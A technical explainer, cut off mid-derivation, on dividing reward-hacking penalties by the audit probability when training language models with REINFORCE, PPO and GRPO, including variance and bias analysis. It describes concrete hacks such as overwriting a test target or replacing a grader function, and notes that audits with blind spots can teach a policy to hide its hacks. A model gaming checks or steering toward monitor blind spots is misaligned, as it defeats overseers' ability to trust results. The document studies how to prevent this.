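# Audit penalties scaled by inverse audit probability in policy-gradient training

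## Training on cheap feedback with occasional audits

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and following instructions. The reward usually comes from an inexpensive source, such as a few software tests, a paid rater's quick judgment, or a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict such judgments. These sources make mistakes. An answer that gets a high reward but fails the real task is called a hack, and training makes hacks more common along with good answers because both are rewarded.

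A developer can discourage hacks by checking a small random share of the answers more carefully and penalizing the hacks that turn up. Since most hacks escape such an audit, the penalty has to be larger than under a full audit, in which the developer checks every accepted answer. The natural correction is to divide the penalty by the audit probability, so if one answer in a hundred is audited, the penalty for a caught hack is a hundred times as large. Survey statisticians have weighted sampled observations in this way since Horvitz and Thompson described the method in 1952. Averaged over many answers, the penalty per hack is then the same as under a full audit. Whether the trained model is also the same depends on how training uses rewards to change the model.

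### How policy-gradient training works

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

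A training step begins with a batch of prompts, for each of which the program samples one or more answers from the policy. The scoring procedure gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$. The program subtracts a baseline $b$, roughly the reward it would expect for that prompt, and the difference is the advantage. It then computes

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad A_i = r_i - b,$$

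and moves the parameters a small distance along $g$, the estimated policy gradient. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes the log-probability up along that direction, a negative advantage pushes it down, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

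The formula comes from differentiating the expected reward for a prompt, which is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$ over all answers. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient equals the average of $r(y) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers drawn from the policy, which can be estimated from a batch of samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change this average, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one and $\nabla \log \pi$ therefore averages to zero. A good baseline reduces the variance of the estimate.

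The policy-gradient derivation never differentiates the reward, which only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. The reward can therefore come from a program, a person or a random draw. With a baseline of zero, a reward of −199 produces a gradient term 199 times as large as a reward of −1 would for the same output.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE used to train language models, was introduced by Schulman and colleagues in 2017. It takes several update steps on the same batch of answers, so the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. PPO measures this drift with the probability ratio, which is the probability of an answer or token under the current policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Once the ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, PPO stops using that answer or token to change the policy. The baseline usually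 comes from a separate network that predicts rewards.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio but needs no value network. It samples a group of answers for each prompt and subtracts the group's mean reward, as a baseline, from each answer's reward. The original form also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving a standardized advantage. A variant omits the division and uses the centered advantage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with both forms in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, a study of how to allocate a limited number of audits.

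If two answers in a group of eight to one programming problem pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, and the other six fail and receive 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The centered advantage is then +0.75 for each passing answer and −0.25 for each failing one.

### Hacks and audits

Suppose one of the two passing answers is a real solution and the other is a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Both have an advantage of +0.75, so the update raises the probability of both.

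Li and colleagues used two environments in which this happens. In Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can pass the supplied test by overwriting the target in its solution file. In the other environment, built from LeetCode programming problems, the grader checks the solution by running a function that the model can replace with its own version.

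Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested an extreme case of this problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that examined only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a right ending, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. The researchers had deliberately included the hints, and had also put hacks in the demonstrations the model learned from before GRPO. The figures therefore show how the update affects a hack the model can already produce, and don't measure how often hacks arise unprompted.

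A developer who watched only the cheap reward during this run would have seen steady progress. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the training record cannot reveal whether accepted answers are correct. Their theorem assumes that the cheap reward accepts every correct answer. It compares a case in which all accepted answers are correct with one in which some are hacks and everything else is the same. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients have the same probability distribution in both cases, so no monitor can distinguish them from the training record alone, even with more scores from the same checker. A programmer who opens a solution and finds a rewritten test function has evidence about correctness that the theorem's monitor lacks, but opening the solution is already a kind of audit.

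Checking every answer carefully is too expensive. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 answers per step produces 256,000 answers. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, checking them all would take more than 42,000 hours, or about twenty working years. Checking one in a hundred would take about 427 hours. Li and colleagues also give expense as the reason for limiting the stronger check, although it was cheap in their own two environments and they limited it there as a choice of experimental design.

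Audits must be random as well as few enough to be practical. If they fell only on certain kinds of prompt, training could produce a policy that solves those prompts properly and hacks the rest. When answers are picked at random after the policy has written them, nothing in the prompt indicates whether the answer will be audited.

Some evidence suggests that auditing a sample of answers can give most of the benefit of auditing all of them. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues' audit-based correction brought correctness to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their correction adds a separate term to the gradient and leaves the rewards unchanged, so the result is stronger evidence for partial auditing in general than for enlarged penalties.

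### The deterrence arithmetic

Let a hack bring a gain of $g$ over the answer that the policy would otherwise have given, let an audit catch it with probability $p$, and let a caught hack cost a penalty $F$. The hack's expected net gain is $g - pF$. It is negative when

$$pF > g, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad F > \frac{g}{p}.$$

At $p = 1\%$, the penalty has to exceed one hundred times the gain. At 0.1%, it has to exceed one thousand times the gain, but the developer pays for a tenth as many audits. By this arithmetic, a large enough penalty can make up for any audit probability above zero. Human systems of punishment are limited because nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own, but a developer can make a program's reward as negative as they like.

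The following figures describe the running example, a single training step with sparse audits.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch | 32 prompts with 8 answers each, 256 answers in all |
| Cheap reward | 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one |
| Hacks | 5% of answers, 12.8 per batch on average |
| Audit probability $p$ | 1% |
| Reward of a hack under a full audit | −1, a penalty of 2 |
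| Scaled penalty | 2 / 0.01 = 200 |
| Reward of a caught hack | 1 − 200 = −199 |
| Caught hacks | 0.128 per batch on average, about one every eight batches |

A hack in this example has a 99% chance of keeping its reward of 1 and a 1% chance of receiving −199. Its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−199) = −1, the same as under a full audit. In Li and colleagues' general form of the rule, a caught hack receives $a + (c - a)/p$, where $a$ is the reward for an accepted answer, $c$ is the reward that a full audit would give a hack, and $p$ is the audit probability.

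Under full auditing, a penalty of 1 would reduce a hack's reward to 0, the same as an honest failure's, so training would favor neither. A penalty of 2 reduces it to −1, as far below an honest failure as the cheap reward had put it above. Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty. In the inequality, $g$ is 1 and the break-even penalty is 100, so a penalty of 200 is twice the break-even value.

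That margin allows for some error in the audits. The calculation above applies to audits that detect every hack they examine. Missing half of them would eliminate the margin by raising the expected reward of a hack from −1 to 0.

The example's batch has the same shape as those in the Countdown-Code experiments of Li and colleagues, but its penalty is much larger relative to the ordinary rewards. Li and colleagues audited 28% of accepted answers, and a caught hack received −5.94 under the scaled penalty, while an accepted answer received 1.2. In the example, the 1% audit probability scales a moderate penalty to two hundred times the size of any ordinary reward in the batch.

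### Random oversight in alignment writing

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what their designers intend, considered random checking well before it became a question about GRPO. Paul Christiano proposed putting a human "in the counterfactual loop". Whenever an automated system needs human feedback, there is a small random chance, 0.001% in Christiano's illustration, that a person reviews the case and responds. In every case, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

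A later forum post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the idea. The developer keeps training the system on a random subset of cases, which are chosen and labelled after the system has committed to its output. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, the labelled cases do not differ noticeably from the unlabelled ones, so good behavior on them carries over to the rest. According to the post, the system may still perform badly after a change in circumstances, while it is adjusting.

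In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a related idea from Christiano, a learner acts in many episodes and has to do well in all of them, but sees its reward in only a few. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists the underlying difficulty, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, among five practical research problems. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of short clips and used it to score everything else.

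In these schemes, a prediction replaces the missing feedback, so every answer gets a score of ordinary size without scaling. But a policy can learn to exploit the predictor's errors, just as it can exploit errors in the original reward. A scaled penalty needs no predictor. It leaves the unaudited answers with their original reward and applies the whole correction to the few hacks that an audit catches.

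William Saunders proposed that step in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The title refers to a problem that Christiano posed and Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes, in which an overseer who sets the rewards may fail to judge an agent's work properly even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. Saunders discusses the example of plagiarism, where an agent has to write an original analysis using a library so large that the overseer can look at only a small part of it. If the agent copies from a book, only the agent knows which one.

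The proposed solution is to compare the analysis with a random set of books and give any match a negative reward inversely proportional to the probability of detection. This can make the expected reward of copying negative, however small that probability is. Saunders quotes a precedent from Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

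Detection probability is harder to handle in this setting than in a random audit, because it varies with the answer. In the simplest version of the scheme, an agent that is unsure whether its text resembles a book it has never seen has reason to prefer topics where an accidental match is unlikely. In Saunders's example, the agent writes about an obscure blog post because an essay on Shakespeare would be more likely to overlap with existing work. Dividing the penalty by each answer's true detection probability would remove this distortion, but nobody knows that probability. Dividing by a lower bound removes part of the distortion and still deters violations that the agent recognizes as such. With random audits, the developer sets $p$ directly, and it is the same for crude and subtle hacks as long as the audit can recognize both.

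Saunders also states that the agent must correctly model how the overseer has modified the reward. This condition became the main point of dispute in the forum discussion of *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. One objection was that a detection with a probability below one in a billion would never occur during training, so training would produce exactly the same agent as if there were no penalty. The reply was that a sufficiently intelligent agent can work out the expected value and act on it without ever experiencing the punishment.

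The reply was that a reinforcement learning agent acquires its goals through training, so very large punishments have to appear somewhere in training. The commenter estimated that the agent needs about $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)/\epsilon^2$ examples to learn the expected reward of an action $a$ to within an error $\epsilon$, where $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)$ is the variance of the reward $R$ for that action. Showing the agent prepared examples of punished plagiarism would shorten the wait, but the agent might then learn to avoid only the methods of copying in those examples.

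For policy-gradient training, the objection is stronger than the reply. A person who reads a notice about fines can change their behavior without ever being fined. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO have no step that computes the policy's expected penalty from the penalty schedule. A model given the audit rule in its prompt might reason about it, but the update would still use only the rewards in the batch. At the rates of the running example, a run of 40 steps, the length that Li and colleagues used, would contain about 512 hacks, and audits would catch about five of them. The penalties on those five would have to replace a penalty of 2 on each of the 512.

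Scaled penalties can deter hacking only if the learner responds to their full size. If some step between the reward and the parameters shrank a penalty of −199 to −19.9, the expected reward of a hack would be 0.99 − 0.199, or about 0.79, which is again higher than the reward for honest failure. Standard training code limits or rescales large values in the reward, the advantage, the probability ratio and the length of the whole update. Developers add these limits to keep rare extreme values from dominating training, so the limits can also shrink a scaled penalty, which is rare and extreme by design.

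## Why dividing by the audit probability keeps the expected gradient correct

Dividing the penalty by the audit probability gives the same expected policy gradient as a full audit, provided the training code does not clip or rescale the penalty afterward. The proof is short, but its assumptions need more attention because ordinary mistakes in running an audit can violate them.

### The derivation

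Let $y$ be an answer that the policy has sampled for a prompt $x$. Let $Z$ be 1 if the developer audits the answer and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of an audit. Let $H$ be 1 if the answer is a hack and 0 otherwise. Let $L$ be the penalty that a full audit would impose on a hack, and let $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the gradient of the answer's log-probability.

Under a full audit, the penalty adds $-H L s$ to the policy gradient. Under sparse audits with a scaled penalty, it adds $-(Z/p) H L s$. Once the policy has written the answer, $H$, $L$ and $s$ are fixed and only the audit draw is random, so

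$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{Z}{p} H L s \,\middle|\, x, y\right] = \frac{H L s}{p}\,\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y] = \frac{H L s}{p}\cdot p = H L s.$$

Averaging both sides over prompts and answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{Z}{p} H L s\right] = \mathbb{E}[H L s].$$

The reward before any audit penalty is the same in both schemes, so the total expected gradients are equal if the baseline doesn't depend on the audit. In the running example, with a baseline of zero, a hack contributes $-199s$ if caught and $s$ otherwise. The average is $-s$, the same as under a full audit.

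Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated draws equals the quantity it estimates. A single draw can still be far off, and in this example every draw is, because a hack never contributes $-s$ itself.

If the penalty $L$ is the same for all hacks, $\mathbb{E}[HLs]$ equals $L$ times the gradient of the total probability of hacks, by the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ from the previous section. The penalty term then pushes that total probability down with strength $L$. The proof also holds when the audit probability differs between answers, as long as the program divides each penalty by the audit probability for that answer.

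### Earlier uses of the estimator

Horvitz and Thompson devised the weighting to estimate a population total from a sample. A surveyor who visits one farm in a hundred counts each visited farm's harvest a hundred times. If large farms have a one-in-ten chance of a visit, the harvest of each large farm visited counts ten times. In a training batch, the 256 answers are the population and the audited answers are the sample. The total being estimated is the penalty term that a full audit would have produced.

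*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) used the weighting in an algorithm much like REINFORCE. The paper studied decisions such as lending, where a bank must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it. The algorithm divides each observed outcome by the probability that the bank would grant that loan, so a borrower who had a one-in-five chance of approval counts five times.

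Moya and colleagues derive the estimator for audits of a language model's answers. They estimate the gradient of the hack probability from $n$ sampled answers as

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{Z_i H_i}{p_i}\, s_i .$$

Only audited hacks contribute to the sum, but $n$ counts every sampled answer, audited or not. Dividing by the number of audited answers instead would correct for sparse auditing twice, making the penalty about a hundred times too large at an audit probability of 1%. Moya and colleagues never audit rejected answers, which does no harm because a rejected answer cannot be a hack.

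### Answers compared within a group

The derivation above assumed a baseline that doesn't depend on the audit. In GRPO the baseline is the group's mean reward, and a caught hack's reward of −199 lowers that mean, which changes the advantage of every other answer in the group.

Li and colleagues prove in Lemma 1 that the expected gradient is still correct with centered advantages. As before, $a$ is the reward of an accepted answer and $c$ that of a hack under a full audit. Let $p_i$ be the probability of auditing hack $i$, and $c_i$ the reward it receives if caught. Hack $i$'s average reward over audit draws is $a + p_i(c_i - a)$. A centered advantage is a weighted sum of the group's rewards with fixed weights, so averaging it over audit draws gives the same number as computing it from the average rewards. The audit scheme therefore affects the expected gradient only through the product $p_i(c_i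 - a)$ for each hack. Under the scaled penalty, $c_i - a$ equals $(c - a)/p_i$, so the product is $c - a$, the same as under a full audit.

The group of eight from the previous section, with one real solution, one hack and six failures, shows the cancellation in numbers.

| Answer | Advantage if the hack escapes (99%) | Advantage if it is caught (1%) | Average | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
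| Hack | +0.75 | −174.25 | −1 | −1 |
| Real solution | +0.75 | +25.75 | +1 | +1 |
| Each failure | −0.25 | +24.75 | 0 | 0 |

When an audit catches the hack, each of the six failures gets an advantage of almost +25, about 33 times what a real solution usually gets. The small negative advantages in the other 99% of cases cancel out these large advantages over many groups, but not within the single update that contains the caught hack.

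Lemma 1 doesn't require audit decisions to be independent. A developer can audit whole groups or pick answers one by one, and if each answer has the same audit probability, the expected gradient is the same and only the noise differs. A larger penalty can also offset a lower audit probability. Auditing 10% of answers with a penalty of 20 gives the same expected gradient as auditing 1% with a penalty of 200. At 1%, an unscaled penalty of 2 lowers a hack's average reward by only 0.02, to 0.98.

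### The audit weight and PPO's probability ratio

Researchers use the name "importance weight" for both the factor $1/p$ and the probability ratio in PPO, but the two correct different things. The probability ratio corrects for how far the policy has drifted since it generated the answers, so it equals 1 at the first update on a batch and then changes with the parameters. The factor $1/p$ corrects for the verdicts that are missing because most answers aren't audited. The developer sets it by choosing the audit probability $p$, and it stays constant through every update on the batch. If $p$ is 1%, the factor is 100.

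PPO multiplies the advantage, which includes the audit weight $1/p$, by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's. A caught hack with an advantage of −199 and a ratio of 0.9 therefore contributes −179.1 to the objective. PPO clips the ratio but not $1/p$, although clipping can still zero the gradient from a caught hack once the ratio falls below the clipping range.

### Wrong or unknown audit probabilities

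The first step of the proof uses $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y] = p$. The $p$ in the penalty must therefore be the true probability of auditing that answer, and it must be above zero for every hack the policy can produce.

Suppose the strong check runs out of time on half of all very long programs, and the training code records those programs as clean. Hacks in very long programs then have an effective audit probability of 0.5%, but the code still uses 1% to weight their penalties. Their expected penalty is 0.005 × 200 = 1 instead of 2, and their expected reward is 0, the same as for an honest failure. In the group of eight above, the average advantage of such a hack would shrink from −1 to −0.125.

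This can happen even when the overall audit rate looks right. If short hacks made up the other half of all hacks and had a real audit probability of 1.5%, the average would still be 1%. Short hacks would have an expected reward of −2 and long ones an expected reward of 0, so training would favor long hacks over short ones. A developer can prevent this by recording the probability with each audit draw and repeating audits that didn't finish.

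A kind of hack that is never audited keeps its full reward of 1. No weight can fix this, because there is no caught example for the weight to multiply. Moya and colleagues therefore exclude accepted answers with zero audit probability from their guarantee.

Kilbertus and colleagues show in a lending simulation that more data doesn't make up for a starting rule that is too strict. A simulated bank wanted at least 70% of its loans repaid. It first lent only to applicants above some credit score, then trained a model on their repayments and used it for later decisions. They drew 10,000 credit scores for each starting threshold. With thresholds of 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. They also prove that a bank cannot reach the best rule if it starts out too strict and never accepts anyone it would previously have rejected. Their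 remedy is to give every applicant some chance of a loan. For audits, this means giving every accepted answer some chance of an audit, including kinds of answer that have looked clean so far.

The audit draw must also be random given the answer. Reviewers therefore can't choose answers by suspicion and then divide by the average audit rate. Suppose they examine 4% of crude hacks and 0.2% of subtle ones, and the program divides the penalty by 1% for both. Crude hacks then have an expected reward of 1 − 0.04 × 200 = −7, while subtle hacks have an expected reward of 0.6, well above that of an honest failure. Dividing by the true probabilities would fix this, but they are unknown when reviewers choose by hunch. A program can meet the condition by giving each answer a suspicion score, converting the score to an audit probability and then drawing at random.

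Kilbertus and colleagues point out that coverage doesn't strictly require randomness, since a bank could approve every $n$-th applicant. A fixed audit schedule works only if an answer's position is unrelated to its content. If the code sorted each batch from shortest prompt to longest, auditing the first two answers would leave long prompts unaudited.

Stopping early also changes the probability that each answer is audited. In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code experiments, about a quarter of answers were hacks at the start and the audit rate was 28%. A batch of 256 answers would contain about 65 hacks, of which the audits would catch about 18. An audit team that stopped after finding the first hack would apply only about one eighteenth of the intended penalty.

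### Wrong verdicts

The proof also assumes that audits penalize every hack they examine and no honest answers. If audits miss a share $m$ of the hacks they examine, the expected penalty falls from $L$ to $(1-m)L$. With a penalty of 2, missing half the hacks they examine removes the whole margin.

An honest answer that an audit wrongly flags also receives the full scaled penalty of 200. Suppose the developer draws audits from all answers, 5% of answers are hacks, and an audit flags every hack it examines but also 1% of the honest answers. Honest answers that an audit would flag then make up 0.95% of all answers, so about 16% of penalties (0.95 / 5.95) fall on honest answers. In the running example, one of these false penalties would occur about every 41 batches.

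A real solution has an expected reward of 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.98, the same as under a full audit with the same error rate. However, a full audit would deduct 2 from one real solution in a hundred, while the sparse audit deducts 200 from one in ten thousand.

As training makes hacks rarer, a larger share of the penalties falls on honest answers. If hacks fall to 0.5% of answers and the audit still flags 1% of honest answers, that share is about two thirds.

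Some automated checks make many more mistakes than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, cites a language model that judged answers to mathematics problems. It accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Suppose a developer used this model to audit accepted answers, 5% of which were hacks, and its error rates stayed the same. The expected rewards would still be in the right order, at about 0.68 for a correct solution and −0.33 for a hack, but about 82% of the penalties, and so most of the large updates, would fall on correct solutions.

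An error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause it. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, among equally correct answers, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the answer. They call it systematic if it depends on a property of the answer, such as a keyword. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python", and the trained model's success rate dropped to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. The model did not exploit another trigger that worked only half the time.

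This experiment concerned the main reward, but the same reasoning applies to audits. If an audit misses a tenth of all hacks at random, the expected penalty for each hack falls by a tenth. If it always misses the same tenth, those hacks keep their full reward and training makes them more common. Penalties can therefore teach the policy to conceal its hacks. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check with blind spots would push the policy toward those blind spots, and other researchers have observed this when training against monitors.

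### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct for them on average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, adapted a method from supervised learning with mislabelled data. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the checker reports. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The corrected reward is

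$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

The average of $\tilde r$ is $1 - \rho^-$ for a correct answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. Substituting these into the formula gives 1 and 0, so the corrected reward equals the true reward on average.

Dividing by the denominator keeps the expected reward correct, just as dividing by the audit probability keeps the expected penalty correct, but in both cases a small divisor increases the variance. In their noisiest test, El Mansouri and colleagues deliberately flipped rewards so that $\rho^+$ was 0.4 and $\rho^-$ was 0.5. The denominator is then 0.1, and the correction turns an accepted answer's reward into 6 and a rejected answer's reward into −4, although the true reward is always 0 or 1. This adds a variance of about 24 for a wrong answer and 25 for a correct one, whereas a reward that can only be 0 or 1 has a variance of at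 most 0.25.

A small model trained on school mathematics problems reached 48.4% accuracy in this test without the correction, 56.3% with it and 74.3% with noise-free rewards. The corrected result was far below the noise-free one even though the researchers knew the exact error rates. With milder noise, this model's gap was smaller, and a second model did better with corrected rewards than with noise-free ones, which the researchers suggest may be a regularization effect.

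The formula also works for audit verdicts. Let $V$ be 1 if the audit calls an answer a hack and 0 if it clears it, let $f$ be the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags, and let $m$ be the share of hacks that it misses. An audited answer should then receive the penalty

$$\frac{L}{p}\cdot\frac{V - f}{1 - f - m}.$$

If $f$ is 1% and the audit misses no hacks, a flagged answer in the running example still loses 200, and an audited answer that is cleared gets a bonus of about 2. Over many audits, the bonuses for honest answers offset the penalties from occasional false flags. If the audit also misses half of all hacks, the penalty rises to about 404 and the bonus to about 4. The average penalty per hack is again 2, but the average squared penalty roughly doubles.

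The correction works only if the two error rates add up to less than one. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues studied when errors in the main reward only slow learning and when they reverse it. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the speed of learning is proportional to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ while this number is positive. Learning stops when the number is zero and goes backwards when it is negative. An audit with $f + m$ above one would flag honest answers more often than hacks, so uncorrected penalties based on it would encourage hacking.

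*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a "backward" correction, which also makes the gradient unbiased, and a "forward" correction, which needs only the rate $\rho^-$. The forward correction reweights the gradient terms so that the expected update has the right direction. One such weighting gives accepted answers a weight of $\rho^-$ and rejected answers a weight of $\rho^- - 1$. Correct answers then average 0 and wrong answers average $-(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)$. This weighting involves no division, so the weights stay between −1 and 1, but the expected gradient is shorter than the true one. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

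Developers rarely know the error rates exactly. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them from 1,494 problems with known answers, and created wrong answers by altering correct ones. Their theory bounds the resulting error in the denominator at about 18% for one reward model and 24% for another, with 95% confidence. An audit's miss rate is harder to measure because it requires a check more reliable than the audit itself. It must also be measured on the hacks the policy produces, which may be harder to spot than deliberately altered answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither correction has been tested against errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

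### Linear advantages and linear steps

Even with perfect audits, the expected gradient is correct only if the advantage is a linear function of the rewards. Subtracting a group mean is linear, and so is subtracting a value network's prediction if the network makes it before the audits. Clipping rewards at a fixed limit is not linear, and it can make hacking worthwhile again, like the shrunken penalty in the previous section. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards is not linear either, because a caught hack increases the divisor.

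The parameter update must also be a linear function of the gradient estimate. Suppose that in some direction the gradient is +1 in 99 batches and −199 in the hundredth, so that the average is −1. If the training code limits the length of every update to 1, the hundredth batch contributes −1 and the average becomes +0.98, so the parameters move the wrong way on average even though the gradient estimate is unbiased. Li and colleagues note that Lemma 1 does not carry over to parameter steps under gradient clipping or adaptive optimizers, which rescale updates using past gradients.

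### From one step to a training run

A single plain gradient step, with no limits, preserves the average of the parameters. The policy's average behavior can still differ because an answer's probability is a nonlinear function of the parameters.

Consider a policy with one parameter $\theta$ that hacks with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, which is 5% at $\theta = -2.944$. Suppose the policy has just produced a hack, and each unit of reward for it moves $\theta$ by 0.05. Under a full audit, the reward of −1 moves $\theta$ to −2.994 and lowers the hack probability to 4.77%. Under sparse audits, $\theta$ has a 99% chance of rising to −2.894, which raises the hack probability to 5.24%, and a 1% chance of dropping to −12.894, where the policy almost never hacks. The average of $\theta$ is −2.994 in both schemes, but the average hack probability under sparse audits is 5.19%, which is higher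 than before the step.

A smaller learning rate reduces this difference. If it were a thousand times smaller, even a reward of −199 would move $\theta$ by only about 0.01, and the probability curve is almost straight over that distance. Moving $\theta$ the same total distance would then take a thousand times as many steps. Moya and colleagues measured the effect of step size in a small problem where they could compute exact gradients, which removed sampling noise. At the largest learning rate they tried, quantities such as the probability of hacks differed from the small-step limit by only about 0.01. Large steps are therefore much less of a problem when the gradient is exact than when it depends on rare large penalties.

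Each training step also changes the answers the policy produces next. In the running example, about 88% of batches contain no caught hack, and in those batches the unaudited reward makes hacks more common. A run that catches a hack early has fewer to correct later. In an unlucky run, hacks may have become more common before the first penalty, which then applies to a different policy with a different gradient. The proof holds for each of these policies, but it doesn't guarantee that the runs end with similar ones. In training runs by Li and colleagues, an unbiased correction ended with clearly lower accuracy than the full audit, even though the two had the same expected gradient.

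## How much noise the scaling adds

Sparse audits estimate the expected gradient much less precisely than a full audit does. In the running example, the scaled penalty has about 105 times the variance of the penalty under a full audit. Nearly all of the extra variance arises because chance determines which hacks the developer audits.

### The variance of one answer's penalty

Let $h$ be the hack rate, the probability that an answer is a hack, and let $X$ be the scaled penalty on one answer. As before, $p$ is the audit probability and $L$ the penalty under a full audit. $X$ equals $L/p$ if the answer is a hack and the developer audits it, which happens with probability $hp$, and is zero otherwise. Therefore

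$$\mathbb{E}[X] = hp\cdot\frac{L}{p} = hL, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X^2] = hp\cdot\frac{L^2}{p^2} = \frac{L^2h}{p},$$

and the variance, which is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = L^2\left(\frac{h}{p} - h^2\right) = \underbrace{L^2h(1-h)}_{\text{full audit}} + \underbrace{L^2h\,\frac{1-p}{p}}_{\text{audit lottery}}.$$

The full-audit term comes from the mix of hacks and non-hacks among the answers, and it doesn't depend on how many answers the developer audits. The audit lottery comes from auditing only some of the hacks. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero.

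| Penalty per answer in the running example | Full audit | Audits at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.19 | 19.99 |
| Part of the variance due to the audit lottery | 0 | 19.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.44 | 4.47 |
| Answers needed to estimate the mean to within 10% | 1,900 | 199,900 |

At an audit probability of 10%, the variance would be about 10 times that of a full audit. Random selection would add as much variance as the full audit already has if the developer audited about half of all answers, and more at lower rates. Li and colleagues derive the same factor for the added variance, $(1-p)/p$, for a correction that audits whole groups and scales the resulting change in the advantages. The factor is 2.6 at the 28% audit rate of their Countdown-Code experiments and 99 at a rate of 1%.

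### Counting catches

The last row of the table uses one standard error as its criterion. Averaging over $n$ answers divides the variance by $n$, so a standard error of 0.01, a tenth of the mean, takes 19.99 / 0.0001 = 199,900 answers, or about 780 batches. A full audit reaches the same precision in seven or eight batches. In general, the squared relative error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{n\,\mathbb{E}[X]^2} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{hp} - 1\right).$$

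The relative error of the estimate doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, because $L$ cancels. The error is roughly $1/\sqrt{nhp}$, where $hp$ is the probability of a catch and $nhp$ is the expected number of catches. Reducing it to 20% takes about 25 catches, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100.

When hacks are rare, the precision of the average penalty depends almost entirely on the number of audits. A sample of $n$ answers contains about $np$ audits, and the variance of the average penalty is close to $L^2h/(np)$. A thousand audits therefore give about the same precision whether the developer spreads them over 100,000 answers or audits every answer in a sample of 1,000. Sparse auditing saves audits only if training can tolerate a noisier penalty than auditing every answer would provide.

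Averaging over a long run may reduce the noise. If the hack rate stayed constant, the average penalty in the running example would have a relative error of about 44% over 40 batches and about 9% over 1,000. But the policy changes during training, so the hack rate may not stay constant.

### From the penalty to the gradient

Each answer contributes $-Xs$ to the gradient's penalty term, where $s$ is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Let $m$ be the average squared length of $s$ among hacks, and let $\mu$ be the average of $s$ among hacks. Adding up the variances of all the gradient's components gives

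$$L^2\left(\frac{hm}{p} - h^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2\right),$$

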